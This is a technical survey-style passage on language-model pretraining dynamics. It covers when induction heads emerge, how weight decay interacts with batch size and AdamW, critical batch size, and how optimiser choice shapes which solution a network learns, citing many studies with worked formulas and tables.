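In pretraining, the main stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) over billions or trillions of tokens. It sees most of this text only once or a few times, whereas the small networks in earlier sections saw the same examples over and over. On its first pass, the model can't have already memorised the text, so its loss on training text and on new text falls together, and there is often no delay to measure. The nearest equivalent to late generalisation is an ability that is missing early in pretraining and then appears abruptly.

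Batch size clearly affects when one such ability appears. Much less is known about weight decay, because most studies of decay in pretraining measure the final loss rather than when abilities appear.

### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If token A was followed by B earlier in the text and A now appears again, the head raises the score of B. A model with such a head can read an unfamiliar full name once and then supply the surname the next time the first name appears. Many researchers think induction heads underlie much of in-context learning, the ability of a model to pick up a task from the input without changing its weights.

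The mechanism normally needs two attention layers. A head in the first layer marks each token with the one before it. A head in the second layer then attends to the token marked with A, which is B, and copies it to the output.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured when these heads form. Their main test feeds the model a sequence of 50 random tokens twice. For each token in the second copy, it records how much attention a head pays to the token that came next in the first copy. The average is the head's prefix-matching score. Because the tokens are random, knowledge of ordinary language doesn't help. The score stays low, rises steeply and levels off, so the researchers fitted three joined straight lines to it and took the first join as the moment of emergence.

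They trained two-layer models with 50 million parameters on a single pass through a billion tokens of web text. In one set of runs, the batch size B went from 4 to 512 sequences, with the context length C (the number of tokens in each sequence) fixed at 1,024. In another, C went from 4 to 2,048 with B fixed at 16. They added models of 125 and 350 million parameters, as well as six published models, the largest with 6.9 billion. No induction heads formed at context lengths of 16 or below. For the other 35 models, the best fit was

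steps to emergence = e^13.26 × B^−0.37 × C^−0.62.

Each step uses B × C tokens, so

tokens to emergence = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38.

Raising B from 16 to 128 therefore cuts the number of steps by a factor of 8^0.37 (about 2.2) but raises the number of tokens by a factor of 8^0.63 (about 3.7). At C = 1,024, the formula gives 2,800 steps and 46 million tokens for the smaller batch, and 1,300 steps and 170 million tokens for the larger one. Grokking can show the same trade-off between steps and data.

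### How good the fit is

Model size had no detectable effect on the timing. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, but this overstates how well the formula fits, because both counts include the factor B × C. In a harder test, Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 28 models at a time and used it to predict steps for the other seven. It explained between 77 and 93 per cent of the variation among those seven.

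Most runs used a single seed. The researchers repeated six combinations of batch size and context length with two more seeds, and the results varied little. Refitting the law to these runs gave a steeper batch exponent of −0.47. The table shows results for the three combinations with C = 1,024, converted from the logarithms in the paper.

| Batch size | Average steps to emergence | Tokens to emergence | Steps from the main law |
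|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3,210 | 53 million | 2,800 |
| 128 | 970 | 127 million | 1,300 |
| 512 | 810 | 426 million | 780 |

The first eightfold increase in batch size cut the number of steps 3.3-fold, but the next fourfold increase cut it by only a sixth. A law with a single exponent doesn't capture this flattening, so it is a poor guide to the effect of enlarging an already large batch.

Larger batches also left weaker induction heads at the end of training. This may only reflect the fixed budget of a billion tokens. At B = 512 that budget allows about 1,900 steps, 1,100 of them after the heads appear. At B = 16 it allows 61,000 steps, nearly all of them after that point. Training the large-batch models for more steps would show whether their heads become as strong.

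### Why context length matters

A longer context adds tokens to each step and repeated patterns to each sequence. To separate these effects, Aoyama and colleagues kept B and C fixed and varied the share of passages that contained a repeated pair of tokens. More repetition made the prefix-matching score rise faster but did not significantly change when it began to rise. They conclude that the timing depends mainly on the number of tokens per step.

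A theoretical result seems to contradict this. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified two-layer transformer that reads a list of labelled items and must give the label of one of them. It proves that, when only the three parameters that form the induction head can change, the time to emergence grows with the square of the context length. Doubling the context would then make the induction head take four times as long to emerge, whereas under the fitted law it takes about a third less time.

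The two results can both hold, because the theory assumes training on the whole data distribution at every step. A longer context then has no gradient noise to reduce, and only makes the search harder by adding items. In real pretraining, it does both. Aoyama and colleagues saw signs that emergence becomes later again at very long contexts. They suggest, but haven't tested, that the harder search delays emergence once extra tokens stop improving the gradient.

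### What weight decay does when text isn't repeated

In the transformers that learn modular addition, weight decay helps remove a memorising solution. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) checked whether it does anything similar in a language model with 124 million parameters. Even without decay, the gap between training loss and loss on new text was close to zero, so there was almost no overfitting to prevent. Yet decay of λ = 0.1 or 0.3 gave a lower final training loss than no decay.

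D'Angelo and colleagues' explanation is that weight decay raises the effective learning rate, roughly η/‖θ‖, by keeping the weights small. The same effect turns normalised weights through a larger angle at each step, but these researchers find it in ordinary transformers that aren't fully normalised.

They tested this by removing weight decay and raising the learning rate during training, so that the ratio η/‖θ‖ at every step was the same as in the run with decay. The two loss curves matched throughout. This is strong evidence that smaller weights weren't useful in themselves here, since a different learning-rate schedule could replace them.

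A higher effective learning rate has a cost as well as a benefit. In a simple linear model trained with SGD, the remaining error after t steps is at most about

(1 − ημ)ᵗ‖θ₀ − θ*‖² + ησ²,

where θ₀ is the starting point, θ* the best solution, μ the smallest curvature of the loss and σ² the gradient noise. A larger η shrinks the first term faster but enlarges the second. This fits the loss curves of the language models. With decay, the loss was higher for much of training because of the noise, then fell below the loss without decay near the end, when the schedule lowered the learning rate and the noise with it. Anyone who compared the two runs halfway through would have picked the wrong one.

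Decay also prevented a numerical failure. Language models often train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only 7 bits for the fraction, against 23 in the 32-bit format. At η = 0.001 with a context length of 1,024, training without decay diverged late on all three seeds and didn't recover. The same setting was stable in 32-bit arithmetic, and adding decay made it stable in bfloat16. Lowering η to 0.0006 also worked but slowed learning. Matching the effective learning rate doesn't prevent the divergence, so in practice decay does more than adjust step size.

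### The averaging time of AdamW

The product ηλ has a second interpretation that shows why batch size and decay belong together. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, rewrote the AdamW update as

θₜ = (1 − ηλ)θₜ₋₁ + ηλqₜ, with qₜ = −(1/λ) m̂ₜ/(√v̂ₜ + ε).

This is the standard form of a running average, so the weights are an average of past updates in which recent ones count most. The influence of an update falls by the factor e^(−ηλ) at each later step. The averaging time is therefore

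1/(ηλ) steps, or B/(ηλ) examples.

An update keeps 37 per cent of its original influence after one averaging time and 5 per cent after three. The influence of the starting weights decays at the same rate. In the addition example, the averaging time is 1,000 steps. The averaging time also determines the rate in the shrinkage law.

Language models use much weaker decay. With η = 0.0006 and λ = 0.1, the averaging time is about 16,700 steps. The table shows this time in tokens for a 20-billion-token run at three batch sizes.

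| Batch size | Steps in the run | Averaging time | Share of the run | λ that keeps the first row's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125,000 | 160,000 | 2.1 billion tokens | 10% | 0.1 |
| 500,000 | 40,000 | 8.3 billion tokens | 42% | 0.4 |
| 2 million | 10,000 | 33 billion tokens | 167% | 1.6 |

With the largest batch, the averaging time is longer than the run, so the model keeps much of its random starting weights and earliest updates even though the decay setting hasn't changed.

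The average is only an interpretation of the algorithm, because each update depends on the weights that earlier updates produced. But some networks give the same outputs when all their weights are rescaled. For these networks, Wang and Aitchison proved that two AdamW runs follow the same path, apart from the overall scale of the weights, if they have the same ηλ at every step and the same ratio of learning rate to initial weight size (and if ε is rescaled to match).

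The researchers expected the best averaging time to cover a fixed number of epochs. To check this, they trained a 124-million-parameter model on a quarter, a half and all of a web-text dataset, for about four epochs each time. The best weight decay, λ, fell as the dataset grew, while the best averaging time in epochs changed much less. They used one seed for each language-model run and held the batch size fixed.

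### Setting batch size and decay together

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, varied the batch size too. They trained about 400 language models, from 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, and expressed the averaging time as a share of the whole run:

τ = B/(ηλD),

where D is the number of training tokens and B is also in tokens. For a 610-million-parameter model, the best τ was stable as the batch grew 32-fold, from 63 to 2,016 sequences. At a fixed learning rate, the best λ therefore rose in proportion to B. Beyond that range, the best τ began to drift.

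Adjusting η instead could keep τ the same, but training became unstable above a certain learning rate. Across eight batch sizes, tuning λ gave the lower loss at six, tuning η gave the lower loss at one, and the two tied at one. The differences were small. At a batch size of 4,032 sequences, for example, tuning λ lowered the loss from 2.755 to 2.733, while tuning η lowered it to 2.754.

However, the best share of the run, τ, falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of tokens per parameter. If a model of fixed size trains on four times as many tokens, the best τ halves, so the averaging time in tokens doubles and the best λ halves. Under Wang and Aitchison's rule of a constant share, λ would fall to a quarter. One study repeated its training data and the other didn't, which may explain the disagreement.

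More than one scaling rule keeps the averaging time fixed. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) multiplies both η and λ by √k when the batch grows k-fold. For a batch four times as large, this rule doubles both, whereas Bergsma and colleagues would quadruple λ alone. Neither rule is likely to be universal, since *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) tested over 200 candidate rules for a combination of Muon and AdamW and found that the best one depended on the training setting.

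A poorly chosen ηλ for the baseline can also make a new method look better than it is. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) argues that a constant decay coefficient makes little sense if weight decay is meant to control training rather than prevent overfitting. It proposes a scaled version for Muon and reports substantially faster training. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) then tuned ηλ for constant decay just as carefully, and about 90 per cent of the gain disappeared at small scale. The original comparison therefore had much the same weakness as Grokfast's. The small remaining advantage grew with model size, so the idea may still be useful for large models.

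### Critical batch size

Larger batches save steps only up to a point. While the batch is small, doubling it nearly halves the number of steps needed to reach a given loss. Once the batch gradient is already close to the true gradient, extra examples add little. McCandlish and colleagues described the trade-off with two formulas:

tokens needed = D_min(1 + B/B_crit)

steps needed = S_min(1 + B_crit/B).

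D_min is the fewest tokens that can reach a given loss, S_min is the fewest steps, and B_crit is the critical batch size. At a batch size of B_crit, training takes 2 × D_min tokens and 2 × S_min steps. At a quarter of B_crit, it takes 1.25 × D_min tokens and 5 × S_min steps, and at four times B_crit, it takes 5 × D_min tokens and 1.25 × S_min steps.

The same curve fits the induction-head results better than a power law does. Fitting the steps formula to the averages at B = 16 and B = 128 gives a critical batch size of about 63 sequences. The formula then predicts 730 steps at B = 512, where the measured average was 810, while a power law through the same two points predicts 440. This is only one check on three batch sizes, but Aoyama and colleagues also suspect that the critical batch size explains the flattening. In their runs at C = 1,024, the final loss was lowest at B = 64, and induction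 heads emerged hardly any earlier when B was raised above 128.

For the final loss, Bergsma and colleagues found that B_crit grows as roughly D^0.46 and doesn't depend on model size once D is fixed. Doubling the training tokens raises it by about 38 per cent. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues had found nearly the same exponent in 2024, with B = 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, but they defined the critical batch as the one that needs 20 per cent more data than the minimum. By the formula above, a batch that meets their definition is a fifth of B_crit, so the two groups' figures are comparable only after conversion. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used Zhang's law to choose its batch sizes, with a 20 per cent safety margin. The law gives a batch of about 390,000 tokens for a run of a billion tokens and 4.1 million for a run of 152 billion.

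Other definitions need fewer complete runs or fewer assumptions. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) starts several short runs from one checkpoint, each with a different batch size, and finds the largest batch whose loss returns to roughly the original level within a set number of tokens. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* uses the largest batch whose final loss is within 0.3 per cent of the best.

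The optimiser can also change how large a batch is useful. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that AdamW soon became unstable and gave diminishing returns as the batch grew, while Muon worked better with large batches. Its Muon runs started with a smaller batch and increased it early in training, raising the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size. With this schedule, Muon reached a lower final loss than AdamW and did better on later tests, while using a larger batch for most of the run.

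### Decay and later fine-tuning

The weight decay that gives the lowest pretraining loss may not give the best model after further training. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained several models at different decay strengths and then fine-tuned them (trained them further on a particular task). The last column of the table gives the strength that produced the best average performance on six reasoning tasks.

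| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best λ for pretraining loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The pretraining weight decay that gave the best results after fine-tuning was above the customary 0.1 in every case, and for four of the five models it was above the value that minimised pretraining loss. Some models therefore had a worse loss before fine-tuning but better results after it. However, λ = 10 badly damaged pretraining, much as excessive decay damages training in small networks.

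The values in both columns fall when the OLMo-2 model trains on seven times as much data. Bergsma and colleagues' law also predicts a decrease, but by a factor of about 2.6 if the batch size and learning rate stay the same, whereas the best λ for pretraining loss fell sixfold. The long runs compared only three strengths (0.1, 0.3 and 1.0), so the true optimum could be some way from the values in the table.

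Han and colleagues suggest that stronger decay makes the model easier to change. In their measurements, it made the model's internal representations easier to separate with a linear rule, constrained the attention matrices and reduced overfitting. These changes accompany the better results but may not cause them. The experiment shows that decay can change useful properties of a model that pretraining loss doesn't reflect.

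### In-context learning that appears and then fades

An ability can also disappear while the training loss is still falling. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained a 12-layer transformer to label images of handwritten characters. Each input contained eight labelled images followed by a ninth to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could find a match and copy its label. It could also memorise the labels of all 1,600 characters without using the examples, because the labels never changed during training.

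To see which method the network was using, the researchers randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to two characters in each input. Only a network that uses the examples can beat 50 per cent on this test. Accuracy rose well above chance, then fell back over a run of up to 50 million steps as the network came to rely on memorised labels. An earlier experiment with the same settings did not show this decline because it stopped at 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked.

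In-context learning still faded when the network was deeper. Training on more characters slowed the fading, and so did making some characters moderately more common than others. When the researchers replaced the images with groups of token representations from real language models, in-context learning again faded wherever it had appeared.

Singh and colleagues call this the opposite of grokking, because the network moves from a more general solution to a less general one, so they tried an L2 penalty (coupled weight decay). Up to a point, stronger penalties reduced the fading, and they seemed to eliminate it. The memorised labels then faded instead. This would follow from circuit efficiency if copying a label from the input needs a smaller weight norm than storing 1,600 labels, but the researchers didn't measure the norm of either circuit.

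Later work shows that the effect of a penalty depends on which parameters it applies to. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) analyses a minimal model in which one parameter, w, controls the attention that in-context learning needs. Without regularisation, w keeps growing and in-context learning never fades. With an L2 penalty on w alone, training stops pushing w up once the network has memorised the data well enough, and the penalty then shrinks it. In this model, regularisation causes the fading that it seemed to prevent in the larger transformer. A penalty on the attention parameters weakens copying, while a penalty on every parameter also discourages memorising.

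*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) explains the fading of in-context learning without invoking a regularisation penalty. In its experiments, a method that takes longer to learn but fits the training data slightly better gradually replaces one that works better on unfamiliar data, because the change lowers the training loss. The two accounts differ on whether fading needs regularisation, and the answer may depend on whether memorising can still lower the loss after in-context learning has formed.

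These networks were trained repeatedly on the same characters, which gave them ample opportunity to memorise them. Ordinary pretraining provides less opportunity for memorisation. The risk is more plausible for small models trained on far more data than usual, sometimes with repetition.

### Grokking-like changes during pretraining

As in grokking, internal changes come before visible success when induction heads form. Aoyama and colleagues found that the prefix-matching score rose slightly before the model could reliably complete a repeated pattern. Part of that gap arises because accuracy counts only the top-ranked token, so it doesn't change when the right token moves from 50,000th place to second. At B = 512, the model appeared to fail the task when measured by accuracy, although the average rank of the right token improved abruptly.

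The two cases differ in other respects. The language models weren't fitting their training text perfectly while failing on new text, so there was no memorising solution for decay to remove. Decay also had little time to act. With λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of at most 0.0005, it could shrink a weight by no more than about 15 per cent before the induction heads formed at B = 16, and 4 per cent at B = 512. In the addition example, by contrast, the parameter norm fell by about two-thirds between memorisation and generalisation. Slow shrinkage of the weights is therefore unlikely to explain when induction heads appear.

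Pretraining might resemble grokking more closely when data is repeated. Han and colleagues cite evidence that stronger weight decay lowers the loss when a language model trains on the same data several times, which suggests that preventing overfitting becomes important again.

None of the experiments described here both varied weight decay in language pretraining and recorded when an ability appeared. Such a sweep may well exist, because these works were not found by searching for one or for grokking in pretraining. The induction-head experiments would be easy to adapt. Training the 50-million-parameter model at several weight decay strengths, with the learning rate and batch size fixed and a few seeds for each, would show whether weight decay changes when induction heads emerge. Repeating the runs with many passes over a smaller text collection would show whether weight decay has more influence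 when the model can memorise its training text.

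## How optimisation choices decide which solution is learned

Two networks can fit the same training set and do equally well on unseen examples, yet differ in how many neurons they use, how well they survive damage and how fast they learn a new task. In small networks, the optimiser and the form of weight decay strongly affect these properties. Researchers dispute how much the optimiser contributes to generalisation itself, because even networks found by random guessing often generalise.

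### Implicit bias

A network with more weights than training examples usually has many weight settings that fit the data perfectly. They all have the same training loss, so the training procedure determines which one the network learns. Researchers call the procedure's tendency to favour some of these solutions implicit bias, because the loss doesn't specify it. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes the widespread belief that this bias is a key reason why large networks generalise without explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

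A model with two weights is enough to show the effect. Suppose that its only training example has inputs 1 and 2 and a correct output of 5. The model fits whenever

θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 5,

which has infinitely many solutions. With the loss ½(θ₁ + 2θ₂ − 5)², the gradient is r(1, 2), where r = θ₁ + 2θ₂ − 5. Gradient descent from (0, 0) can therefore move only along the direction (1, 2). It stops at θ = (1, 2), the solution with the smallest parameter norm.

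Adam finds a different solution, in which both weights equal 5/3. The second weight's gradient is always twice the first's, so its m̂ and √v̂ are also twice as large, and the factor of two cancels when Adam divides m̂ by √v̂. Ignoring the tiny constant ε, both weights therefore move by the same amount at every step.

A third rule multiplies each weight's gradient by the size of the weight. The weights have to start slightly away from zero, because a weight of zero would never change. When both weights start at 0.01 and the steps are small, the second grows much faster than the first and accounts for nearly all of the model's output.

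| Rule | θ₁ | θ₂ | Sum of squared weights | Output for new inputs 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| Adam | 1.67 | 1.67 | 5.56 | 5.00 |
| Steps scaled by weight size | 0.16 | 2.42 | 5.89 | 2.73 |

All three solutions fit the training example exactly, but they give different answers for a new one. The best answer depends on the true rule, which can't be determined from one example.

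The starting point matters too. Gradient descent started at (2, −1) ends at (3, 1), because the starting weights are at right angles to (1, 2) and training moves the weights only along (1, 2). Adding a weak L2 penalty leaves a single best solution close to (1, 2), which both gradient descent and Adam would approach. In a deep network, the penalised loss can have many minima, so the optimiser can still affect which solution is learned with weight decay.

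The loss function also affects which solution gradient descent favours. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) summarises earlier results that gradient descent tends towards small weights under squared error, and towards a class boundary far from the training examples under logistic loss.

### The same algorithm in different numbers of neurons

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of choice in networks that grok. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on 60 per cent of the input pairs for addition modulo 31. The standard runs used full-batch Adam with a learning rate of η = 0.001 and coupled weight decay of λ = 0.001.

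To count the neurons that the network relies on, they measured the norm aⱼ of the weights leading out of each neuron j in the first hidden layer, and calculated

effective number of neurons = (Σaⱼ)²/Σaⱼ².

This measure equals 100 when 100 neurons have equal outgoing weights and the rest have none. The standard network used about 154 of its 256 neurons. About 84 were nearly unused, with outgoing weights below a tenth of the layer's average.

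The network became this concentrated during the grokking delay. When it first fitted the training set, by epoch 100, its effective number of neurons was at least 255. By the time test accuracy reached 95 per cent, between epochs 1,250 and 1,500, the number had fallen to between 150 and 172, and it changed little afterwards.

Every learning rule that led to grokking produced the trigonometric algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found. For the standard network, Sager and colleagues fitted a purely trigonometric formula to the logits on the training pairs, and the formula gave the right answer for every unseen pair. They found no sign of a known alternative algorithm. But across the optimisers they tested, trigonometric terms explained only 42 to 68 per cent of the variation in the logits, so the networks share a method but do not perform identical computations.

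### Equalising the gradients

Sager and colleagues suspected that neurons fall out of use because they receive small gradients. They call the gradient of a neuron's incoming weights its credit. In credit equalisation, they rescale this gradient before Adam uses it:

gⱼ ← gⱼ × (average gradient norm in the layer)/‖gⱼ‖.

Rescaling every neuron's gradient to the same norm, without changing its direction, raised the effective number of neurons from 154 to 254. Training loss and parameter norm stayed within a few per cent of their usual values, but test accuracy fell from 99.8 to 97.6 per cent.

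Outgoing weights may overstate how evenly the computation is spread across neurons. When measured instead by removing each neuron in turn and recording the change in the correct answer's logit, the effective number of neurons rose from about 108 to 205. The equalised network also relied on more frequencies. Keeping only the six strongest frequencies in the input weights left the standard network with 86 per cent test accuracy and the equalised one with 69 per cent.

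The method also works on a network that has already grokked. After a switch to equalised gradients, the effective number of neurons passed 243 within 300 epochs, and test accuracy stayed above 98 per cent. The reverse switch took effect much more slowly. After 30,000 epochs of standard training, the effective number of neurons in an equalised network had dropped to about 185 and was still falling.

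### Why coupled decay leaves neurons unused

Adam rescales coupled weight decay together with the gradient, so a neuron with a small gradient still gets full-sized updates, but they mostly push its weights towards zero. Equalisation prevents this by making small gradients larger relative to the decay term.

Sager and colleagues tested this explanation by rescaling the gradient and the decay term separately. In the table, sⱼ is the factor that equalises the gradient of neuron j.

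| Gradient multiplied by | Decay multiplied by | Effective number of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 155 |
| sⱼ | 1 | 254 |
| 1 | 1/sⱼ | 254 |
| sⱼ | sⱼ | 147 |

Changing only the weight decay had the same effect as equalising the gradients. Equalising the gradients did not have this effect when the decay changed by the same factor. This is strong evidence that the ratio of gradient to decay determines whether a neuron stays in use.

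With AdamW, which keeps decay out of this rescaling, the same network used about 233 neurons without equalisation and 246 with it. Equalisation made no difference in a transformer like the one Nanda and colleagues studied. Most of the grokking transformers in earlier sections used AdamW, so the contrast between 154 and 254 neurons probably doesn't apply to them.

AdamW doesn't always avoid this problem, however. In a transformer with 4,096 neurons in its hidden layer, the gradients became so small that the constant ε dominated Adam's denominator. Weight decay then shrank the weights of neurons with small gradients faster than the updates could grow them, and the effective number of neurons fell to about 61 per cent of the layer.

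The same ratio mattered in a language model with 30 million parameters. Under Adam with coupled decay, 24 per cent of the hidden units were nearly unused. Balancing each unit's decay against its gradient cut this to 1.3 per cent and lowered the validation loss from 1.378 to 1.367. Ordinary AdamW did better, with 0.9 per cent unused and a loss of 1.330.

### Comparing optimisers

Sager and colleagues also replaced Adam with eight other optimisers. The table gives results for six of them, with the delay in epochs. Training was full batch, so each epoch is one step.

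| Optimiser | Effective number of neurons | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 152 | 1,300–1,550 |
| RMSProp | 120 | 1,200–1,350 |
| Lion | 137 | 650–700 |
| LARS | 157 | 500–650 |
| Muon | 134 | 7,450–7,800 |
| Shampoo | 142 | 12,200–13,100 |
| Nero | 252 | 4,450–7,000 |

The delay before generalisation varied more than twentyfold across optimisers, yet all except Nero left the network concentrated in 120 to 157 neurons. The delay is therefore a poor predictor of how many neurons a network will use. The delays also aren't a fair comparison of the optimisers' speed, because most ran at Adam's learning rate without tuning.

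The researchers attribute Nero's result to the way it rescales gradients separately for each neuron. But Nero was also the only one of the eight to run without weight decay, which by their own explanation pushes neurons out of use. Adam-mini, which also rescales per neuron but includes coupled decay in the rescaling, used only about 150 neurons. Better support comes from an experiment in which groups of neurons shared one equalising factor. Groups of eight or more had almost no effect, pairs raised the effective number of neurons to about 193, and giving each neuron its own factor raised it to 254.

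Networks trained with some learning rules fitted the training set, but their test accuracy stayed near zero for 15,000 epochs. One of these rules kept only the sign of each gradient entry before passing it to Adam, and two sent errors backwards through fixed random weights. At the end of training, the component of these networks' weights in directions that don't affect the training outputs had a norm of 26 to 135, compared with 5 to 9 in networks that grokked. This fits Kim's account, in which leftover weights delay generalisation, though the norm didn't predict the outcome among runs that used the same rule.

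### Robustness and transfer

Spreading the computation over more neurons makes a network harder to break but slower to adapt to some new tasks. Sager and colleagues compared the standard and equalised networks after both had learned addition.

| Test | Standard | Equalised | New network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most damaging neurons removed before accuracy falls below 50% | 23 | 61 | – |
| Share of smallest neurons removable at 90% accuracy | 62% | 20% | – |
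| Epochs to learn subtraction | 640 | 1,540 | 1,410 |
| Epochs to learn multiplication | 1,800 | 1,940 | 1,200 |

The equalised network performed better after its most important neurons were removed, but the standard network was easier to compress because many of its neurons did almost nothing.

Those idle neurons also helped it learn subtraction, which uses the same frequencies as addition but combines them differently. Removing these neurons first raised the time to learn subtraction from 652 to 1,204 epochs. The equalised network took 1,480, so the removal eliminated about two-thirds of the advantage. The advantage disappeared for tasks that only relabel the answers to addition, such as a + b + 7 modulo 31. Both trained networks learned multiplication more slowly than a new one.

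The smallest circuit that researchers can extract when interpreting a trained network depends on the training procedure as well as the task. In networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, removing as many neurons as possible while keeping 95 per cent accuracy left an average of 73 neurons after standard training and 171 after equalised training.

### Weight decay and rank

Weight decay can also reduce the rank of a weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions it uses. A matrix of rank two can still connect to every neuron in a layer, so a lower rank doesn't necessarily mean that fewer neurons are in use.

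One reason is that networks multiply weights together. Suppose that a connection of strength w is the product of two weights, a and b. The sum a² + b² is smallest when the two are equal in size, and the decay penalty is then

(λ/2)(a² + b²) = λ|w|.

Decay on a single weight would add a penalty of (λ/2)w² instead. Its pull fades as w approaches zero, while the pull of λ|w| stays constant and can remove weak connections completely. The same applies to products of matrices, with the strength of each direction in place of |w|. In Ersoy and Wiesner's two-layer linear network, for example, a penalty of 0.2 reduces feature strengths of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.6, 0.3 and zero, which lowers the rank from three to two.

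*Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) studies this effect in attention layers, which also multiply trainable matrices together. The paper cites evidence that reducing the rank of a language model's attention matrices after training can make the model perform worse on later tasks, so low rank isn't always desirable there.

A second argument uses the fact that decay gradually erases old updates. In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example has rank one, so a batch gradient has rank at most B. After n steps of SGD, decay has multiplied the old weights by (1 − ηλ)ⁿ, and the rest of the matrix is a sum of n batch gradients with rank at most nB. *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network* (2022) derives a bound from this. Apart from a relative error ε, and with λ defined as in earlier sections, the rank is at most about

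B ln(2/ε)/(ηλ).

This limit on the rank is the averaging time in examples, B/(ηλ), multiplied by ln(2/ε). The formula suggests that smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger decay should all lower the rank. But the limit is far too loose for typical settings. With B = 128, ηλ = 0.0001 and ε = 0.01, it allows a rank of 6.8 million, far above the possible rank of any matrix in an ordinary image network.

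Chen, Yi and Yang (2024), in *Towards Better Generalization*, proved that after enough training with SGD and weight decay, the weight matrix of a ReLU network has a rank of about two. In their experiments, the low rank didn't appear without decay. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), decay also produced low-rank matrices, and too much of it shrank the weights to zero. Networks with moderate decay could perform better than those with none, and some with very strong decay and much lower rank still generalised.

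Low-rank weights are enough for modular addition. A circuit with five frequencies needs one cosine and one sine for each, so it can represent the input numbers with ten directions. Along with circuit efficiency, this may help explain why weight decay favours the general solution in these networks, but none of the rank experiments above tested this explanation on a grokking task.

### Choosing an optimiser for the solution it finds

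Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers should design optimisers for the kind of solution they produce as well as for speed. A network's architecture determines which functions it can represent, but the optimiser helps determine which of them training can reach.

Pascanu and colleagues' main example is Shampoo, an optimiser that accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradient of another, whereas Adam largely treats each weight separately. They expected Shampoo to make fewer unnecessary changes to the weights and so disturb the network's existing representations less. They trained small networks on three versions of the MNIST digits in turn, each with the pixels rearranged differently, and tuned the settings separately for each optimiser. Averaged over ten seeds, Shampoo gave better accuracy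 across the three versions than SGD or AdamW, because the networks forgot less of the earlier ones. The networks trained with Shampoo also had internal representations with a lower effective rank.

In a second test, a network learned the digits two at a time, with one pass through the data for each pair. After training with Adam, it was accurate only on the last pair, and lowering the learning rate didn't help. With Shampoo, it kept some accuracy on earlier pairs.

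These experiments don't show that the lower rank caused the better memory, because the optimisers also differ in other ways. Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to proposed methods. The results are compatible with those on modular addition, where networks with spare neurons learned subtraction faster, but that experiment measured new learning rather than forgetting.

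Their other example is the rule in the third row of the worked example, which scales each step by the size of the weight. In general form it is

θ ← θ − η|θ|^β g, with β > 0.

Small weights then barely move unless there is no other way to reduce the loss, so the network ends up with a few large weights and many close to zero. This makes training slower and harder to tune, but the trained network is much easier to compress.

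Pascanu and colleagues accept that changing the architecture could achieve the same thing. The sparse rule, for example, began as a change to how the network represents its weights. However, they point out that anyone adapting a large pretrained model can usually change the optimiser but not the architecture.

The optimiser also affects the loss barriers between solutions. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) compares SGD with a quasi-Newton method, which uses curvature to choose its steps and does not use random batches. These barriers tended to be lower for SGD, even when early stopping gave both methods adequate test performance.

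### Large batches and sharp minima

An older debate is about whether small batches lead to better solutions because their gradients are noisier. In 2016, Keskar and colleagues reported that networks trained with large batches generalised worse and ended in sharper minima, where small changes to the weights raise the loss more. One explanation was that gradient noise pushes a network out of sharp minima, so it can settle only in flat ones.

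Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that a flat minimum and a sharp one can represent the same function, because sharpness depends on how the network represents it. In a model with weights u and v, output uvx and loss ½(uv − 1)², every pair of weights with uv = 1 gives the same outputs, but the largest curvature at such a point is u² + v². This is 2 when u = v = 1 and about 100 when u = 10 and v = 0.1.

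In this example, weight decay favours the pairs with uv = 1 that have the smallest u² + v², which are also the flattest. In a large network, the solutions with the smallest parameter norm need not be the flattest.

Hoffer and colleagues showed in 2017 that better settings could reduce the harm from moderately large batches. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) then tested the largest possible batch in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, replacing batches of 128 with all 50,000 training images and changing the training procedure in stages.

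| Training procedure | Steps | Accuracy on unseen images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
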